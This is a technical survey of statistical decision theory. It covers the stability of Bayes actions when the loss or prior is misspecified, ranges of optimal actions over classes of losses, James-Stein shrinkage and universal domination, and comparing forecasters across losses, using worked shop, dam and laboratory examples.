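The stock loss is unbounded when demand is unbounded, yet Kadane and Chuang prove that it is strongly stable whenever some order has a finite expected loss. It is stable because changing the order by one unit changes the loss by at most the larger of b and 1, however extreme demand is. Under squared error, changing the estimate by one unit can change the loss by any amount if the state is extreme enough. Suppose the shop with b = 9 has overlooked a 0.1% chance that a million customers come. Including that chance raises its best order only from 90 to 90.09, and the regret of ordering 90 is 0.0004. A forecaster who overlooked the same chance would report mean demand as 50 instead of 1,050, and the regret under squared error would be about a million.

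However, limited growth alone does not guarantee stability. Another of their examples can be read as a shop whose supplier never charges more than 1 in total for unsold goods, while a shortage still costs 1 per unit. If we add a probability of 1/n that demand exceeds the current order by 2n, keeping that order adds an expected cost of 2, while ordering enough for the extreme case costs at most about 1, however large n is. The regret therefore does not go to zero as n grows.

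### Later results on stability

Salinetti (1994) proved that such runaway actions distinguish unstable problems from stable ones. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, give a version of the theorem in which the loss and the model of the data are fixed and only the prior varies. Under a mild continuity condition, the problem is strongly stable if and only if, for every ε and every sequence of priors converging to the original, the agent can find actions within ε of optimal that stay in a bounded range.

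This version uses a weaker form of strong stability, in which the agent acts on the fixed prior while the truth varies around it. Kadane and Chuang had conjectured that letting the agent's own opinion vary too would make no difference. Kadane and Srinivasan report that it can make a difference, although the two notions coincide for the smooth, strictly convex losses they study.

Squared error causes less trouble in their setting because the agent has data. Suppose a measurement with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 comes out at 0. Overlooking a prior probability of 0.1% that the state is 1000 hardly matters, because the measurement all but rules that state out. This is reassuring only to the extent that the agent trusts its model of the data. Kadane and Chuang saw no reason to think that people know the likelihood better than the prior. An instrument that occasionally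 fails, for example, will produce extreme errors far more often than a normal distribution implies.

For smooth, strictly convex losses, Kadane and Srinivasan also show that strong stability makes the best action a differentiable function of the prior. Mixing a small fraction t of another distribution into the prior moves the best action roughly in proportion to t. The regret from not adjusting the action is roughly proportional to t², for the same reason that a small error in b did the shop little harm.

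### Regret can stay small when the best action jumps

An agent's regret can be small even when its action is far from the best one. Suppose the shop with b = 9 can also close for the day, at a fixed cost that replaces its usual losses. The shop estimates this cost at 45.1, so it opens and orders 90 units, with an expected loss of 45. If closing really costs 44.9, the shop should close and order nothing. The error of 0.2 in the loss makes the shop order 90 units too many, but its regret is only 0.1.

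Even without jumps, the best action can move much more than the loss does. With b = 9, an order that misses the best one by x units has a regret of x²/20. If ε is 0.1, the additive bound allows a regret of up to 0.2, and so an error of up to 2 units in the order. To cut that possible error to a tenth, the shop must make its working loss a hundred times as accurate. Abraham and Cadre find the same pattern in an example with losses close to squared error, where 100 times as many observations shrink the gap between the best actions to roughly a tenth and the largest regret to roughly a hundredth.

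Stanca shows that if the options form a compact set and their payoffs are bounded and continuous, the best achievable expected utility changes continuously with the agent's probabilities. If there is also a unique best option, near-optimal choices converge to it. The best order for the shop that can close for the day is so sensitive because the shop's top options are nearly tied. In finite problems, one can measure how close such a tie is with the robustness radius, which Jansen and Schollmeyer define in *Robust Bayes Acts under Prior Perturbations* as the largest change in the prior under which an act remains optimal.

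Kadane and Srinivasan proposed measuring sensitivity by how fast the optimal action moves. Salinetti commented that an agent who compares actions by their expected losses should measure sensitivity by expected loss too. Kadane and Srinivasan agreed that this criterion was very important.

In the reverse case, the agent comes very close to the best action and still has a large regret, which supports Salinetti's view. Suppose a flood barrier costs 1 per metre, and a barrier that is too low leads to a loss of 100. The town needs 5 metres, but the engineer believes 4.99 is enough and builds to that height. The barrier is one centimetre too low, and the regret is almost 100. The additive bound is no use here, because the engineer's loss function and the true one differ by 100 at 4.99 metres. *Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations* (Royset, 2019) uses a distance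 that also allows for small sideways shifts between the graphs of two functions. By that measure, the engineer's loss function is within 0.01 of the true one. The resulting theorem guarantees that some nearly optimal height lies within a centimetre of the engineer's choice. The 5-metre height meets that condition, but the town still floods with a barrier of 4.99 metres.

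## The range of optimal actions over a class of losses

An agent that doesn't know its exact loss function can often still put bounds on it. The shop may be sure that a unit of unmet demand costs between one and nine times as much as an unsold unit. It can then work out the best order under every loss function within these bounds and see how much the orders differ. Statisticians call this check Bayesian loss robustness.

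### Three summaries of the disagreement

The analyst starts with a working loss and chooses a class around it that includes every loss the client cannot rule out. The analyst then uses the data to update the probabilities for the state in the usual way and finds the Bayes action for each loss in the class. Abraham and Cadre study three summaries of the results: the range of these Bayes actions, the largest regret of the Bayes action under the working loss, and the range of that action's expected loss.

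Suppose the shop works with b = 4 but allows for any value from 1 to 9. The Bayes action under the working loss is to order 80 units, and the Bayes actions over the whole range run from 50 to 90. The largest regret from ordering 80 is 9, at b = 1, and the regret at b = 9 is 5. The expected loss of ordering 80 is 32 + 2b, which lies between 34 and 50.

The range of expected loss is the hardest of the three to interpret. Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, points out that adding a constant to a loss can change the expected loss a great deal without changing the Bayes action. If the shop also did not know whether its rent was 0 or 100, the range would widen to between 34 and 150, but the comparison between orders would stay the same. The range of actions can also mislead, since a gap of 40 units sounds large but only the regret measures what the shop stands to lose.

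### Ways to build the class

The simplest class is a list of alternative loss functions. Harrouche, Fellag and Atil (2024) mention a review that lists eight loss functions and the resulting estimators in credibility theory, which insurers use to set premiums.

A parametric family replaces the list with one adjustable formula. A common choice is LINEX, which Ruggeri traces to Varian (1975). If Δ is the estimate minus the truth, the loss is

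exp(αΔ) − αΔ − 1,

up to a positive factor. When α is positive, the loss grows exponentially for large overestimates and roughly linearly for large underestimates. When α is negative, the roles reverse, and when α is close to zero the loss is nearly proportional to squared error. The analyst can find α by asking how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose a laboratory estimates the weight of a sample in grams. With α = 1, overestimating by one gram costs 0.72 and underestimating by one gram costs 0.37. So a client who thinks that neither error is more than about twice as bad as the other has, in effect, put α between −1 and 1. The formula then fills in answers that the client never gave. With α = 1, a five-gram overestimate is 36 times as bad as a five-gram underestimate.

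Mixture classes contain every weighted average of some set of convex losses, meaning losses whose graphs never bend downwards as the action changes. The client has to specify less for these classes, naming the component losses but not their weights. Ruggeri notes that the Bayes action for any mixture lies between the lowest and the highest Bayes actions of the components.

A contamination class contains losses of the form (1 − ε)W + εM, where W is the working loss and M can be any loss in some set. It suits a client who trusts the working loss "90%", but that figure means little unless the client limits the size of M. If W has b = 1 and M has b = 9, a 10% weight on M raises the best order from 50 to 64. If M has b = 1,000, the same weight raises it to 99.

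The analyst can also define the class by a band, with a lower and an upper bound. For a band on the loss itself, the client states the smallest and largest loss that each consequence could bring. The restaurant chain might have said that missing a branch's turnover by 10% to 20% costs between 1,000 and 3,000 euros. For a band on the derivative of the loss with respect to the action, the client states the least and the most that one more unit could add to the loss. A shopkeeper can probably answer that question more easily, because it concerns a single lost sale rather than a formula.

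Ruggeri complains that mathematics, more than practice, has driven the choice of classes and tools in robust Bayesian analysis, and finds very few applications. Bands on the derivative suit both practice and mathematics, because they are fairly easy to describe and easy to compute with.

### Why two extreme losses are enough

A band on the derivative contains infinitely many losses, but the analyst needs to examine only two. Let L₋ be the loss on the upper edge of the band, where raising the action costs the most or saves the least, and let L₊ be the loss on the lower edge. For every loss L in the class, every state and every action,

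L₊′ ≤ L′ ≤ L₋′,

where the prime denotes the derivative with respect to the action. Averaging over the state preserves these inequalities, so they also hold for the expected losses. Suppose the expected values of L₋ and L₊ are convex, with unique minima at a₋ and a₊.

Below a₋, the expected value of L₋ falls as the action rises. The expected value of every other loss in the class falls at least as fast there, so none has its best action below a₋. Similarly, none has its best action above a₊. Each action in between is best for some weighted average of L₋ and L₊, which also lies inside the band. The Bayes actions therefore fill the interval from a₋ to a₊. In *Analytic approximation of the interval of Bayes actions*, Abraham and Cadre take this result from Abraham and Daurès (1999).

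The largest regret also comes from one of the two edges. Suppose the agent chooses a, and the best action under the true loss L is some lower action c. Then

regret of a under L = E L(a) − E L(c) ≤ E L₋(a) − E L₋(c) ≤ regret of a under L₋.

The first inequality holds because the expected value of L₋ rises at least as fast as that of L between c and a. The second holds because c does no better than a₋ under L₋. If the best action is higher than a, the same steps bound the regret of a by its regret under L₊. So the largest regret over the class is the larger of these two.

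For the shop, L₋ has b = 1 and L₊ has b = 9. The class now includes every loss under which each further missed sale costs between 1 and 9. For example, the first ten missed sales might cost 1 each and the rest 9 each, or a missed sale might cost more on busy days. Including these losses does not widen the range of 50 to 90 or raise the largest regret of 9.

A band on the loss itself gives a much weaker result. Suppose the shop knows only that its loss lies between the b = 1 loss and the b = 9 loss, and it allows losses that jump up and down as the order changes. One such loss equals the lower edge at an order of 10 and the upper edge everywhere else, which makes 10 the best order. The Bayes actions now range from 5.3 to 94.7, and the largest regret of ordering 80 rises from 9 to 25. Abraham and Cadre use this kind of band to find the range of expected loss, where irregular losses cause no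 problem and the range is just the difference between the expected losses at the two edges.

### Estimating a normal mean

Abraham and Cadre illustrate the method by estimating the mean μ of a normal distribution with known variance. The working loss is half the squared error, so its derivative is the error. In the class, the derivative can be anywhere between k₁ and k₂ times the error. One extreme member of the class therefore multiplies the working loss by k₂ for overestimates and by k₁ for underestimates, and the other does the reverse.

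After the agent sees the data, its probabilities for μ are normal with mean m and variance V. The optimal action under the working loss is m. If k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the optimal action under the loss that weights overestimates twice as heavily as underestimates is the point where the expected overestimate is half the expected underestimate, which is 0.276 standard deviations below m. By symmetry, the optimal action under the opposite extreme, which gives underestimates double weight, is 0.276 standard deviations above m. Reporting m has a maximum regret of 0.054V and an expected loss between 0.5V and V.

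All three summaries shrink as the data accumulate, because V is roughly proportional to 1/n after n observations. The range of estimates is a multiple of the standard deviation √V, so it shrinks like 1/√n. The other two are multiples of V, so they shrink like 1/n. With enough measurements, the laboratory does not need to know which of these losses its client has.

### The height of a dam

The flood dam behaves differently. In Abraham and Cadre's version, which they adapt from a 1973 book by Ulmo and Bernier, each metre of dam costs 10, and each metre by which the peak water level exceeds the dam costs 100. Peak levels follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. Averaging over them gives the working loss for a dam of height a:

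W(θ, a) = 10a + (100/θ) exp(−aθ).

The factor exp(−aθ) is the probability that the water tops the dam. One more metre costs 10 and saves 100 times this probability, so the best height is 2.3/θ, at which the water tops the dam one time in ten.

The two extreme losses multiply W by a factor that depends on the height. For L₋, which favours low dams, the factor rises from about 0.5 for no dam to 1.5 for a very high one. For L₊ it falls from about 1.5 to 0.5. Both factors equal 1 at the height that is optimal under W.

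Abraham and Cadre simulated 100 peak levels with θ = 0.5, which gives an average level of two metres. The simulated levels added up to 193.6 metres. Starting from a standard vague prior, they found a best height of 4.5 metres under the working loss, 2.7 under L₋ and 7.7 under L₊. With θ = 0.5, the water would top the lowest of these dams about 26% of the time and the highest about 2%. The largest regret of building to 4.5 metres was 19.5, about the cost of two metres of dam under the working loss.

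More observations would make the agent surer of θ, but the best heights would still differ because the losses differ. After 100 observations, the standard deviation of θ is only 10% of its mean. If the agent knew that θ was exactly 0.5, the best heights would be 2.8 metres under L₋, 4.6 under W and 7.8 under L₊. The range would still be five metres and the largest regret about 20.

### Disagreement that data can remove

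If all the losses have the same optimal action when θ is known, the range of Bayes actions shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. Otherwise, the range approaches the one that would remain if θ were known. Abraham (2001), in *Asymptotic Limit of the Bayes Actions Set Derived from a Class of Loss Functions*, gave conditions for this convergence, and Abraham and Cadre found its rate. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the losses are smooth and have unique best actions, and that the usual estimate of θ has an error of order 1/√n. The set of Bayes actions then comes within a distance of order 1/√n of its limit.

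The largest regret of the working action also approaches its limit at the rate 1/√n. If all the losses have the same optimal action once the agent knows θ, the limit is zero and the regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In that case it shrinks faster than the range of actions because the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Abraham and Cadre suggest using these results when planning a study to choose n large enough that the regret is very likely to be within a stated margin of its limit.

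This condition requires θ to be something the data can eventually reveal. Past sales reveal the distribution of demand but not tomorrow's demand, so the shop's range stays at 50 to 90 units. If advance orders narrowed tomorrow's demand to a band ten units wide, the range would shrink to one four units wide.

Estimation problems usually satisfy the condition, because a perfect estimate is best under any sensible loss. This is also why disagreements about the prior tend to fade. The prior and the loss enter only as a product, so changing the prior is equivalent to multiplying squared error by a weight that depends on θ. That weight cannot change the best estimate once the agent knows θ, as long as every prior in the class gives reasonable probability to values near the truth.

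In an estimation problem, the range shrinks at a rate that depends on the shape of the losses near zero error. For the LINEX loss and a normal distribution with mean m and variance V, the best estimate is m − αV/2, so the range has width V when α runs from −1 to 1. If the laboratory has almost no prior information and each measurement has a standard deviation of 10 grams, V is 1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000.

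| Class of losses | Shift from m after 100 measurements | Shift from m after 10,000 | Largest regret after 100 | Largest regret after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative between 1 and 2 times the error | ±0.28 g | ±0.028 g | 0.054 | 0.00054 |
| LINEX, α from −1 to 1 | ±0.50 g | ±0.005 g | 0.15 | 0.000013 |

Under the first class, an overestimate can be twice as bad as an underestimate of the same size, however small the error. Under LINEX, the two kinds of error become equally bad as they shrink, so the range of optimal actions narrows faster. Abraham and Cadre attribute the slower rate for the first class to its extreme losses, which have no second derivative at zero error. *Asymptotics in Bayesian decision theory with applications to global robustness* (Abraham, 2005) derives the rates for losses of this kind.

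The statistical model matters for the rates as well. Arias, Hernández and colleagues, in *Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions*, estimate the upper limit of a uniform distribution under losses that aim at any quantile up to 80%. Their largest observation falls below the smallest value their prior allows, which is 5, so the estimates start at 5. The range above that is about 0.72 after 10 observations, 0.080 after 100 and 0.0080 after 1,000, which is a rate of 1/n. (They print smaller ranges, because their formula gives the 20% quantile instead of the 80% one.)

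Agreement between the losses does not show that the model is right. Abraham and Cadre's theorems also cover wrong models, where θ is the value the estimates converge to. If the scale reads two grams too high, every loss in the laboratory's class will eventually lead to almost the same wrong weight.

### Non-dominated actions

An agent that will not choose between the losses can still discard dominated actions. One action dominates another if its expected loss is no higher under any loss in the class and is lower under at least one. Unlike domination between procedures, this comparison takes the data as given and compares actions across losses instead of states.

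*Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions* (Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues, 2009) describes the non-dominated actions when the losses are convex. An action below all the Bayes actions is dominated, because raising it lowers the expected loss under every member of the class. An action above them all is dominated too, because lowering it has the same effect. If the losses are strictly convex, any move between the lowest and the highest Bayes action raises the expected loss under at least one member, so the non-dominated actions are exactly the interval from the lowest to the highest. For losses like the shop's, the paper shows that this interval runs from one quantile of the agent's distribution to another, which again gives 50 to 90.

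The interval can contain actions that are not optimal for any loss in the class. If the shop considers only b = 1 and b = 9, an order of 70 is not a Bayes action, but no other order dominates it. A Bayes action can also be dominated when there are ties. Suppose demand is either 40 or 60, with equal probability. Under b = 1, every order from 40 to 60 is equally good, while under b = 9 the best order is 60. So 60 dominates all the others, and reporting a range of 40 to 60 would wrongly suggest that the shop has to choose between the two losses, when 60 is optimal under both.

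Without convexity, the two ends of the range can be a poor guide to the actions between them. According to Arias-Nicolás and colleagues, *Issues in Bayesian loss robustness* (Martín, Ríos Insua and Ruggeri, 1998) showed that measures based on the range can mislead. For example, if b = 9 and a shop can close for the day at a cost between 44.9 and 45.1, its best choice is either to close or to order 90 units, depending on the exact cost. Ordering 45 units has an expected loss of 146, more than three times that of either extreme, even though it looks like a cautious compromise in a range of 0 to 90.

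The non-dominated set is usually too large to settle the decision. One way to choose from it is to take the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues object that this action's regret can still be large relative to the minimum expected loss. In their example, the loss is squared error and the agent has three candidate distributions, with means 0, 0.5 and 1 and variances 10, 5 and 0.1. The estimate with the smallest worst-case regret is 0.5. Under the third distribution, its expected loss is 0.35, which is 250% above the minimum of 0.1. They propose the "least sensitive" action, which minimizes the largest percentage increase in expected loss over the minimum. In the example, this action is 10/11, and its expected loss is at most 8.3% above the minimum under any of the three distributions.

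The shop's least sensitive order is 75, which, for any b between 1 and 9, costs at most 25% more than the best order for that b. Multiplying one of the losses by a constant does not change these percentages, so the shop does not need a common scale. But like the ratio bound, the percentages depend on where zero is, so adding a fixed rent of 100 moves the least sensitive order to 77.

### How much depends on the class

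Abraham and Cadre admit that their class of losses for the dam is large, which is much of the reason for the five-metre range. If the factors on the working loss ran from 0.9 to 1.1 instead of from 0.5 to 1.5, with the same pattern and with θ known to be 0.5, the best heights would run from 4.1 to 5.2 metres, and the largest regret would fall from about 20 to 0.8. A town that trusts its cost estimates to within 10% can build to 4.6 metres without worrying much about the loss, but if it trusts them only to within 50%, it has a real problem that better hydrological data would not solve.

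The form of the class can matter as much as its width. Both classes in the laboratory example fit a client who thinks neither kind of one-gram error is more than about twice as bad as the other. After 100 measurements LINEX gives the wider range, because it penalizes large overestimates so heavily. After 10,000 measurements its range is less than a fifth as wide as the other. A third analyst might choose losses equal to the size of the error raised to various powers, a family that Ruggeri also lists. For a symmetric distribution, m is optimal under all of these losses when the power is at least 1, so this analyst would report no disagreement, but only because the family contains no loss that treats overestimates and underestimates differently.

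A narrow range is reassuring only if the class includes the kinds of error the client is worried about. A wide range is harder to interpret, because it may come from losses that nobody holds. For classes of priors, Ruggeri advises asking experts further questions to narrow the class, or collecting more data, and reporting the range alongside the chosen answer if neither is possible. When the losses have different optimal actions even with θ known, only the questions can help. The shop could ask whether a missed sale costs more than 4. If it does, the range shrinks to between 80 and 90, and otherwise to between 50 and 80. *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ruggeri, Martín and Ríos Insua, 2003) offers tools for finding the direction in which a small change to the prior or the utility most easily reverses a preference, and it is sensible to ask about that direction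 first.

Ruggeri's work for a gas company shows how much asking experts more questions can narrow the range, although the class there contained priors, not losses. The company wanted to know which of eight kinds of cast-iron pipe to replace first. When the analysts described the experts' opinions by three quantiles, the estimated failure rate of the worst kind lay between 0.147 and 0.305 per kilometre per year, which overlapped with the range for the next worst, 0.116 to 0.167. With seven quantiles, the ranges narrowed to 0.187–0.249 and 0.127–0.147 and no longer overlapped. Ruggeri still criticized the original ranking because it relied on posterior means and therefore on squared error, a loss that came from the statisticians, not the company.

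## Procedures that are better for every loss in a class

An agent can discard a procedure without choosing between its candidate losses if another procedure has lower risk under all of them. It needs no weights, common scale or prior. But the condition is demanding, because the other procedure must do at least as well in every state under every loss. Much of what statisticians know about when this happens comes from the problem of estimating several means at once.

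### The James-Stein estimator

Suppose a laboratory measures p separate quantities once each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Write θ for the list of true values and X for the list of measurements. The usual estimate of θ is X itself. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, X has a risk of p in every state, and no estimator has a lower maximum risk. Stein nevertheless proved in 1956 that other estimators dominate X when p is at least 3. James and Stein found an explicit one in 1961, as *A new perspective on dominating the James-Stein estimator* (2025) recounts:

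(1 − (p − 2)/|X|²) X,

where |X|² is the sum of the squared measurements. It multiplies all the measurements by the same factor, which is close to 1 when they are large.

To see why this helps, replace p − 2 with a constant c. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, integration by parts gives E[(Xᵢ − θᵢ)g(X)] = E[∂g/∂Xᵢ] for any sufficiently smooth function g. Applying this to the shrinkage term gives

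risk = p − c(2(p − 2) − c) E[1/|X|²].

The risk is below p for every θ if c lies between 0 and 2(p − 2), and such a c exists only when p is at least 3. The best choice is c = p − 2. The risk then falls from p to 2 if all the true values are zero, but the gain almost disappears when θ is far from zero.

When |X|² is below p − 2, the factor is negative, so the estimates have the opposite sign from the measurements. The positive-part version replaces the negative factor with zero and dominates the original.

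The p quantities need not be related. In *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators*, De Luca and Magnus quote Thompson's complaint that he saw no reason to combine estimates of mosquito density in Houston, the temperature of Mars and the national product of ancient Persia. Thompson blamed the criterion, and De Luca and Magnus agree. Because the loss adds up the errors, a better estimate of the temperature of Mars can offset a worse estimate of mosquito density.

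The improvement also extends beyond squared error. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, describes a 1966 paper in which Brown showed that, for each of a wide range of convex losses and error distributions, some estimator dominates X when p ≥ 3. But Brown's estimator depends on the loss through a matrix Q. If the loss gives the squared errors known weights, Q has those weights on its diagonal, and the estimator shrinks the more important quantities less. So the agent has to know the loss to find the right estimator.

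Even the threshold of three dimensions depends on the loss. In another of Brown's examples, the weight on each squared error is proportional to (1 + θᵢ²) raised to the power r/2. Some estimator dominates X if p is above (2 − r)/(1 − r), which is 11 when r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, no estimator dominates X, whatever p is.

### When the weights are unknown

In 1975 Brown studied estimation problems in which the separate losses cannot be combined because no one has decided how much each one matters. The agent then wants an estimator that improves on X for every set of weights it considers possible.

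If all weights are possible, no such estimator exists. One possible loss puts all the weight on the first quantity. The other measurements are then irrelevant noise, and no estimator dominates X₁ as an estimate of a single normal mean. The same argument applies to each of the other quantities, so the agent has to use every measurement, unadjusted, as its estimate.

A narrower class leaves some room. Repeating the calculation above with weights w₁, ..., wₚ shows that shrinking by c/|X|² lowers the weighted risk in every state if

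0 < c ≤ 2(Σwᵢ/w_max − 2),

where w_max is the largest weight. A suitable c exists only if no single quantity has half the total weight or more. Suppose the laboratory measures ten quantities and knows that none is more than three times as important as another. Then c = 4 improves on X for all such weights, although the James-Stein choice of c = 8 does not. If one quantity could be nine times as important as the rest, no c would work.

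The danger is greatest for a quantity unlike the others. Suppose nine of ten true values are 0 and the tenth is about 3.2. The James-Stein estimator lowers the total risk from 10 to 6.2. It lowers the risk for each of the nine from 1 to 0.37 but raises the risk for the tenth from 1 to 2.9. De Luca and Magnus quote Lehmann and Casella's remark that nobody wants a less reliable blood test to improve the laboratory's average.

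De Luca and Magnus therefore compare the whole matrix of mean squared errors instead of only the sum of its diagonal. One estimator strongly dominates another if it is at least as good for every linear combination of the quantities, and better for some combination in some state. They prove that an estimator cannot strongly dominate X if it multiplies all the measurements by a common factor that depends only on |X|². In simulations with five quantities, all truly zero, the James-Stein estimator lowers the average risk per quantity from 1 to 0.40. The positive-part version lowers it to 0.28, and an estimator that Hansen designed to keep maximum regret low lowers it to 0.20. For each of the three, the risk of the worst combination exceeds 1 at some values of θ, and the low average of Hansen's estimator comes with poor results on that measure. The positive-part version does strongly dominate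 the original James-Stein estimator, so an agent choosing between those two does not need to know the weights.

An agent with partial information about the weights can do better than using X as its estimate. Lin and Mousa (1982), in *Minimax Estimation of a Multivariate Normal Mean Under a Quadratic Loss Function*, assume that the agent has an estimate of each weight from independent data. In one example, a firm estimates a mean for each of several products, and errors matter more for products in high demand. The firm does not know demand but can estimate it from an economic index. Lin and Mousa construct a shrinkage estimator whose risk never exceeds that of X when p is at least 3. The guarantee averages over errors in the estimated weights, and the firm has to know roughly how large those errors tend to be.

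Having many similar cases also helps. Suppose an education authority has average scores for 20 schools in three subjects, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, and does not know how to weight the subjects. Matsuda and Strawderman (2020) prove in *Estimation under matrix quadratic loss and matrix superharmonicity* that an estimator by Efron and Morris has lower risk than the raw scores for every weighted combination of the subjects, provided there are at least two more schools than subjects. If all the true values are zero, the risk for each subject falls from 20 to 4. The authority needs to know nothing about the subject weights, but the loss still adds up squared errors over the schools with equal weights, so the guarantee does not extend to a school that cares only about its own results.

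### When only the distance matters

The agent may instead know that all the quantities matter equally but not know how fast the loss grows with the error. Hwang considers every loss that is a nondecreasing function of the distance between the estimate and θ. One estimator universally dominates another if its risk is no higher for any of these losses in any state, and is lower for at least one loss and state.

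Hwang shows that this is the same as a stochastic ordering of the distances. For every θ and every threshold t, the better estimator must be no more likely to miss by more than t, and it must be less likely to for some θ and t.

One direction of the proof needs only a special loss, equal to 1 if the distance exceeds t and 0 otherwise. The risk under this loss is the probability of missing by more than t, so an estimator that is better for every loss must satisfy the ordering. For the other direction, take any nonnegative, nondecreasing loss L and write D for the distance. Then

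E[L(D)] = ∫ P(L(D) > s) ds,

where s runs from zero to infinity. Since L never falls as D grows, L(D) exceeds s exactly when D passes some threshold. The better estimator is no more likely to pass any threshold, so its integral is no larger.

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) proposes comparing procedures by the whole distribution of loss instead of its mean, and uses the James-Stein estimator as a test case. Manski and Tetenov simulated three means, all zero, with 100 million draws. The James-Stein estimator was less likely than the observation X to have a squared error above thresholds up to about 12, but more likely to have one above higher thresholds.

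They had no proof of the reversal, but a short one exists. When the true means are all zero and |X|² equals w, the squared distance is w for the usual estimate and w − 2 + 1/w for the James-Stein estimate. The 1/w term becomes huge when all three measurements are near zero. As a threshold rises, the probability that 1/w exceeds it falls only as a power of the threshold, whereas the probability that w exceeds it falls exponentially. The squared distance exceeds 20 with probability 0.26% for the James-Stein estimate and 0.017% for the usual one.

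The positive-part version removes this problem, and in their simulations, Manski and Tetenov found no θ for which it failed. They left open whether it always does better, but Hwang had already shown in 1985 that it does not. When the measurements are normal with equal variances and independent errors, no positive-part James-Stein estimator universally dominates X in any dimension.

Suppose θ is at a distance R from zero. Whenever X falls inside a certain ball around zero, the positive-part estimate is exactly zero and misses by R. In most of the half of the ball nearer θ, X would have missed by less than R. Under a normal distribution, the probability that X lands in the ball falls roughly like exp(−(R − s)²/2), where s is the ball's radius, while the probability that X misses by R or more falls like exp(−R²/2). For large R, X is much more likely to land in the ball than to miss by R or more,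 so the positive-part estimator is more likely than X to miss by at least R. With three means and R = 6, the probability of missing by at least 6 is about 8.5 in 100 million for the positive-part estimator and 7.5 in 100 million for X. A simulation with 100 million draws could not reliably detect this difference.

The result therefore depends on the tails of the error distribution. Hwang also considers errors with a multivariate t distribution, which makes large errors much more common, and finds positive-part estimators that universally dominate X when p is at least 3. No estimator does so with one or two means. With t errors, the probability of landing in the ball falls faster with R than the probability of an error of size R, so the ball does not prevent universal domination. For normal errors, Hwang obtains improvements by narrowing the classes of losses slightly, to bounded losses that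 Hwang considers fairly practical.

Unequal precision can also make improvement possible. In a linear model, the data are Aθ plus normal errors, where θ is the vector of coefficients and the known matrix A is the design of the study. If A′A is the identity matrix, the least squares estimates of the coefficients are independent and equally precise. Brown and Hwang proved in 1989 that no estimator universally dominates least squares in this case. If A′A is not the identity, some estimator does once there are enough coefficients, and four are enough in one special case. By the ball argument, this may be because a much noisier estimate of one coefficient already causes large errors more often than shrinking the other estimates would.

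Whether an estimator can universally dominate least squares also depends on how distance is measured. Hwang allows the loss to depend on (θ − δ)′D(θ − δ), where δ is the estimate and D is a given matrix. If D = A′A, the loss depends on errors in the fitted values instead of the coefficients. Rescaling the coefficients then reduces the problem to the equal-precision case, where nothing universally dominates least squares. An analyst who does not know whether people will use the coefficients or the fitted values cannot rely on the improvement over least squares.

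### One estimator, many minimax problems

A less demanding aim is an estimator that is minimax for every loss in the class, even if it does not dominate its rivals. Halkiewicz (2025), in *Minmax Exclusivity Classes for Power-Type Loss Functions*, claims that this is impossible when the losses are different powers of the error. Halkiewicz calls a set of losses an exclusivity class if no estimator is optimal both for a loss inside it and for a loss outside it. The paper argues that each power belongs to a separate class.

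The mean of a normal sample is a counterexample. Johnstone reports Brown's result that, for a single normal mean, no estimator dominates the sample mean under any symmetric loss that never falls as the error grows and does not grow too fast. Every positive power of the absolute error meets these conditions. The risk of the sample mean is the same for every θ, so an estimator with a lower maximum risk would have a lower risk everywhere and would dominate it. The sample mean is therefore minimax for absolute error, squared error and every other positive power, and it is also minimax for all other symmetric bowl-shaped losses.

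Halkiewicz's theorem assumes either that θ lies in a bounded range or that the risk of every estimator grows without limit as θ does. Neither assumption holds for an unrestricted normal mean. An appendix nevertheless applies the conclusion to the sample mean, arguing that subtracting a small constant α lowers the risk when the loss is the absolute error raised to a power slightly above 2. The argument has a sign error in a derivative. For example, when the power is 4 and there is one measurement, the risk is 3 + 6α² + α⁴, which is smallest at α = 0.

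The general claim also fails when the range is bounded. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the data carry no information about it. Guessing ½ is minimax for every power of at least 1, because any other guess is further from one of the ends. The proof rules out such cases by treating the maximum risk as a smooth function of the estimator, but here the maximum risk has a kink at ½, as maxima often do. The proof also contains an invalid step, from the fact that no loss belongs to two of the classes to the conclusion that no estimator is minimax for two powers.

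Some estimators stop being minimax when the loss changes. With three means, the positive-part James-Stein estimator is minimax for summed squared error, but not for a loss that is 1 when the estimate misses by at least 6 and 0 otherwise. Under that loss, its risk at R = 6 is higher than the risk of the estimator X, which is constant.

### Testing whether one forecaster is better for every loss

In practice, an analyst comparing two forecasters has to estimate their error distributions from past forecasts. Jin, Corradi and Swanson proposed tests for this comparison in 2017. The widest class of losses they consider contains essentially every loss that never falls as the error moves away from zero in either direction. Unlike Hwang's class, it includes losses that treat overestimates and underestimates differently. One forecaster is at least as good as the other for all these losses if, for every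 x above zero, it is no more likely to have an error above x and no more likely to have one below −x. The analyst estimates these probabilities and checks whether the estimates violate these conditions by more than chance would explain.

Forecasters often can't be ranked over such a wide class. Suppose one forecaster's errors are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and another's are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Under squared error, the first has a risk of 1.25 and the second a risk of 4. But the second is better under a loss that equals 1 for any positive error and 0 for any negative one, because its errors are positive 50% of the time, compared with 69% for the first. If the analyst can rule out asymmetric losses, the first forecaster is better under all the remaining ones.

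The wide class also contains losses that nobody holds. If errors lie between −1 and 1, one of these losses penalizes only errors below −0.999. Restricting the class to symmetric convex losses removes such cases, but it does not always produce a ranking. In Gneiting's simulation, the statistician beat the pessimist under squared error but narrowly lost under absolute error. Both losses are symmetric and convex, so neither forecaster is better for the whole class. (For forecasts that are themselves probabilities, one can make a similar comparison across decision thresholds.)

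If a test's null hypothesis is that one forecaster is better for every loss, rejecting it shows only that the other forecaster is better for some loss, which may be a strange one. Failing to reject it may just mean that the record of forecasts is short.

### Choosing between sources of data

An agent may also have to choose what data to collect before it knows its loss. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one experiment is at least as good as a second for every loss exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. Garbling means replacing each result with a random one, using probabilities that depend on the original result but not on the state.

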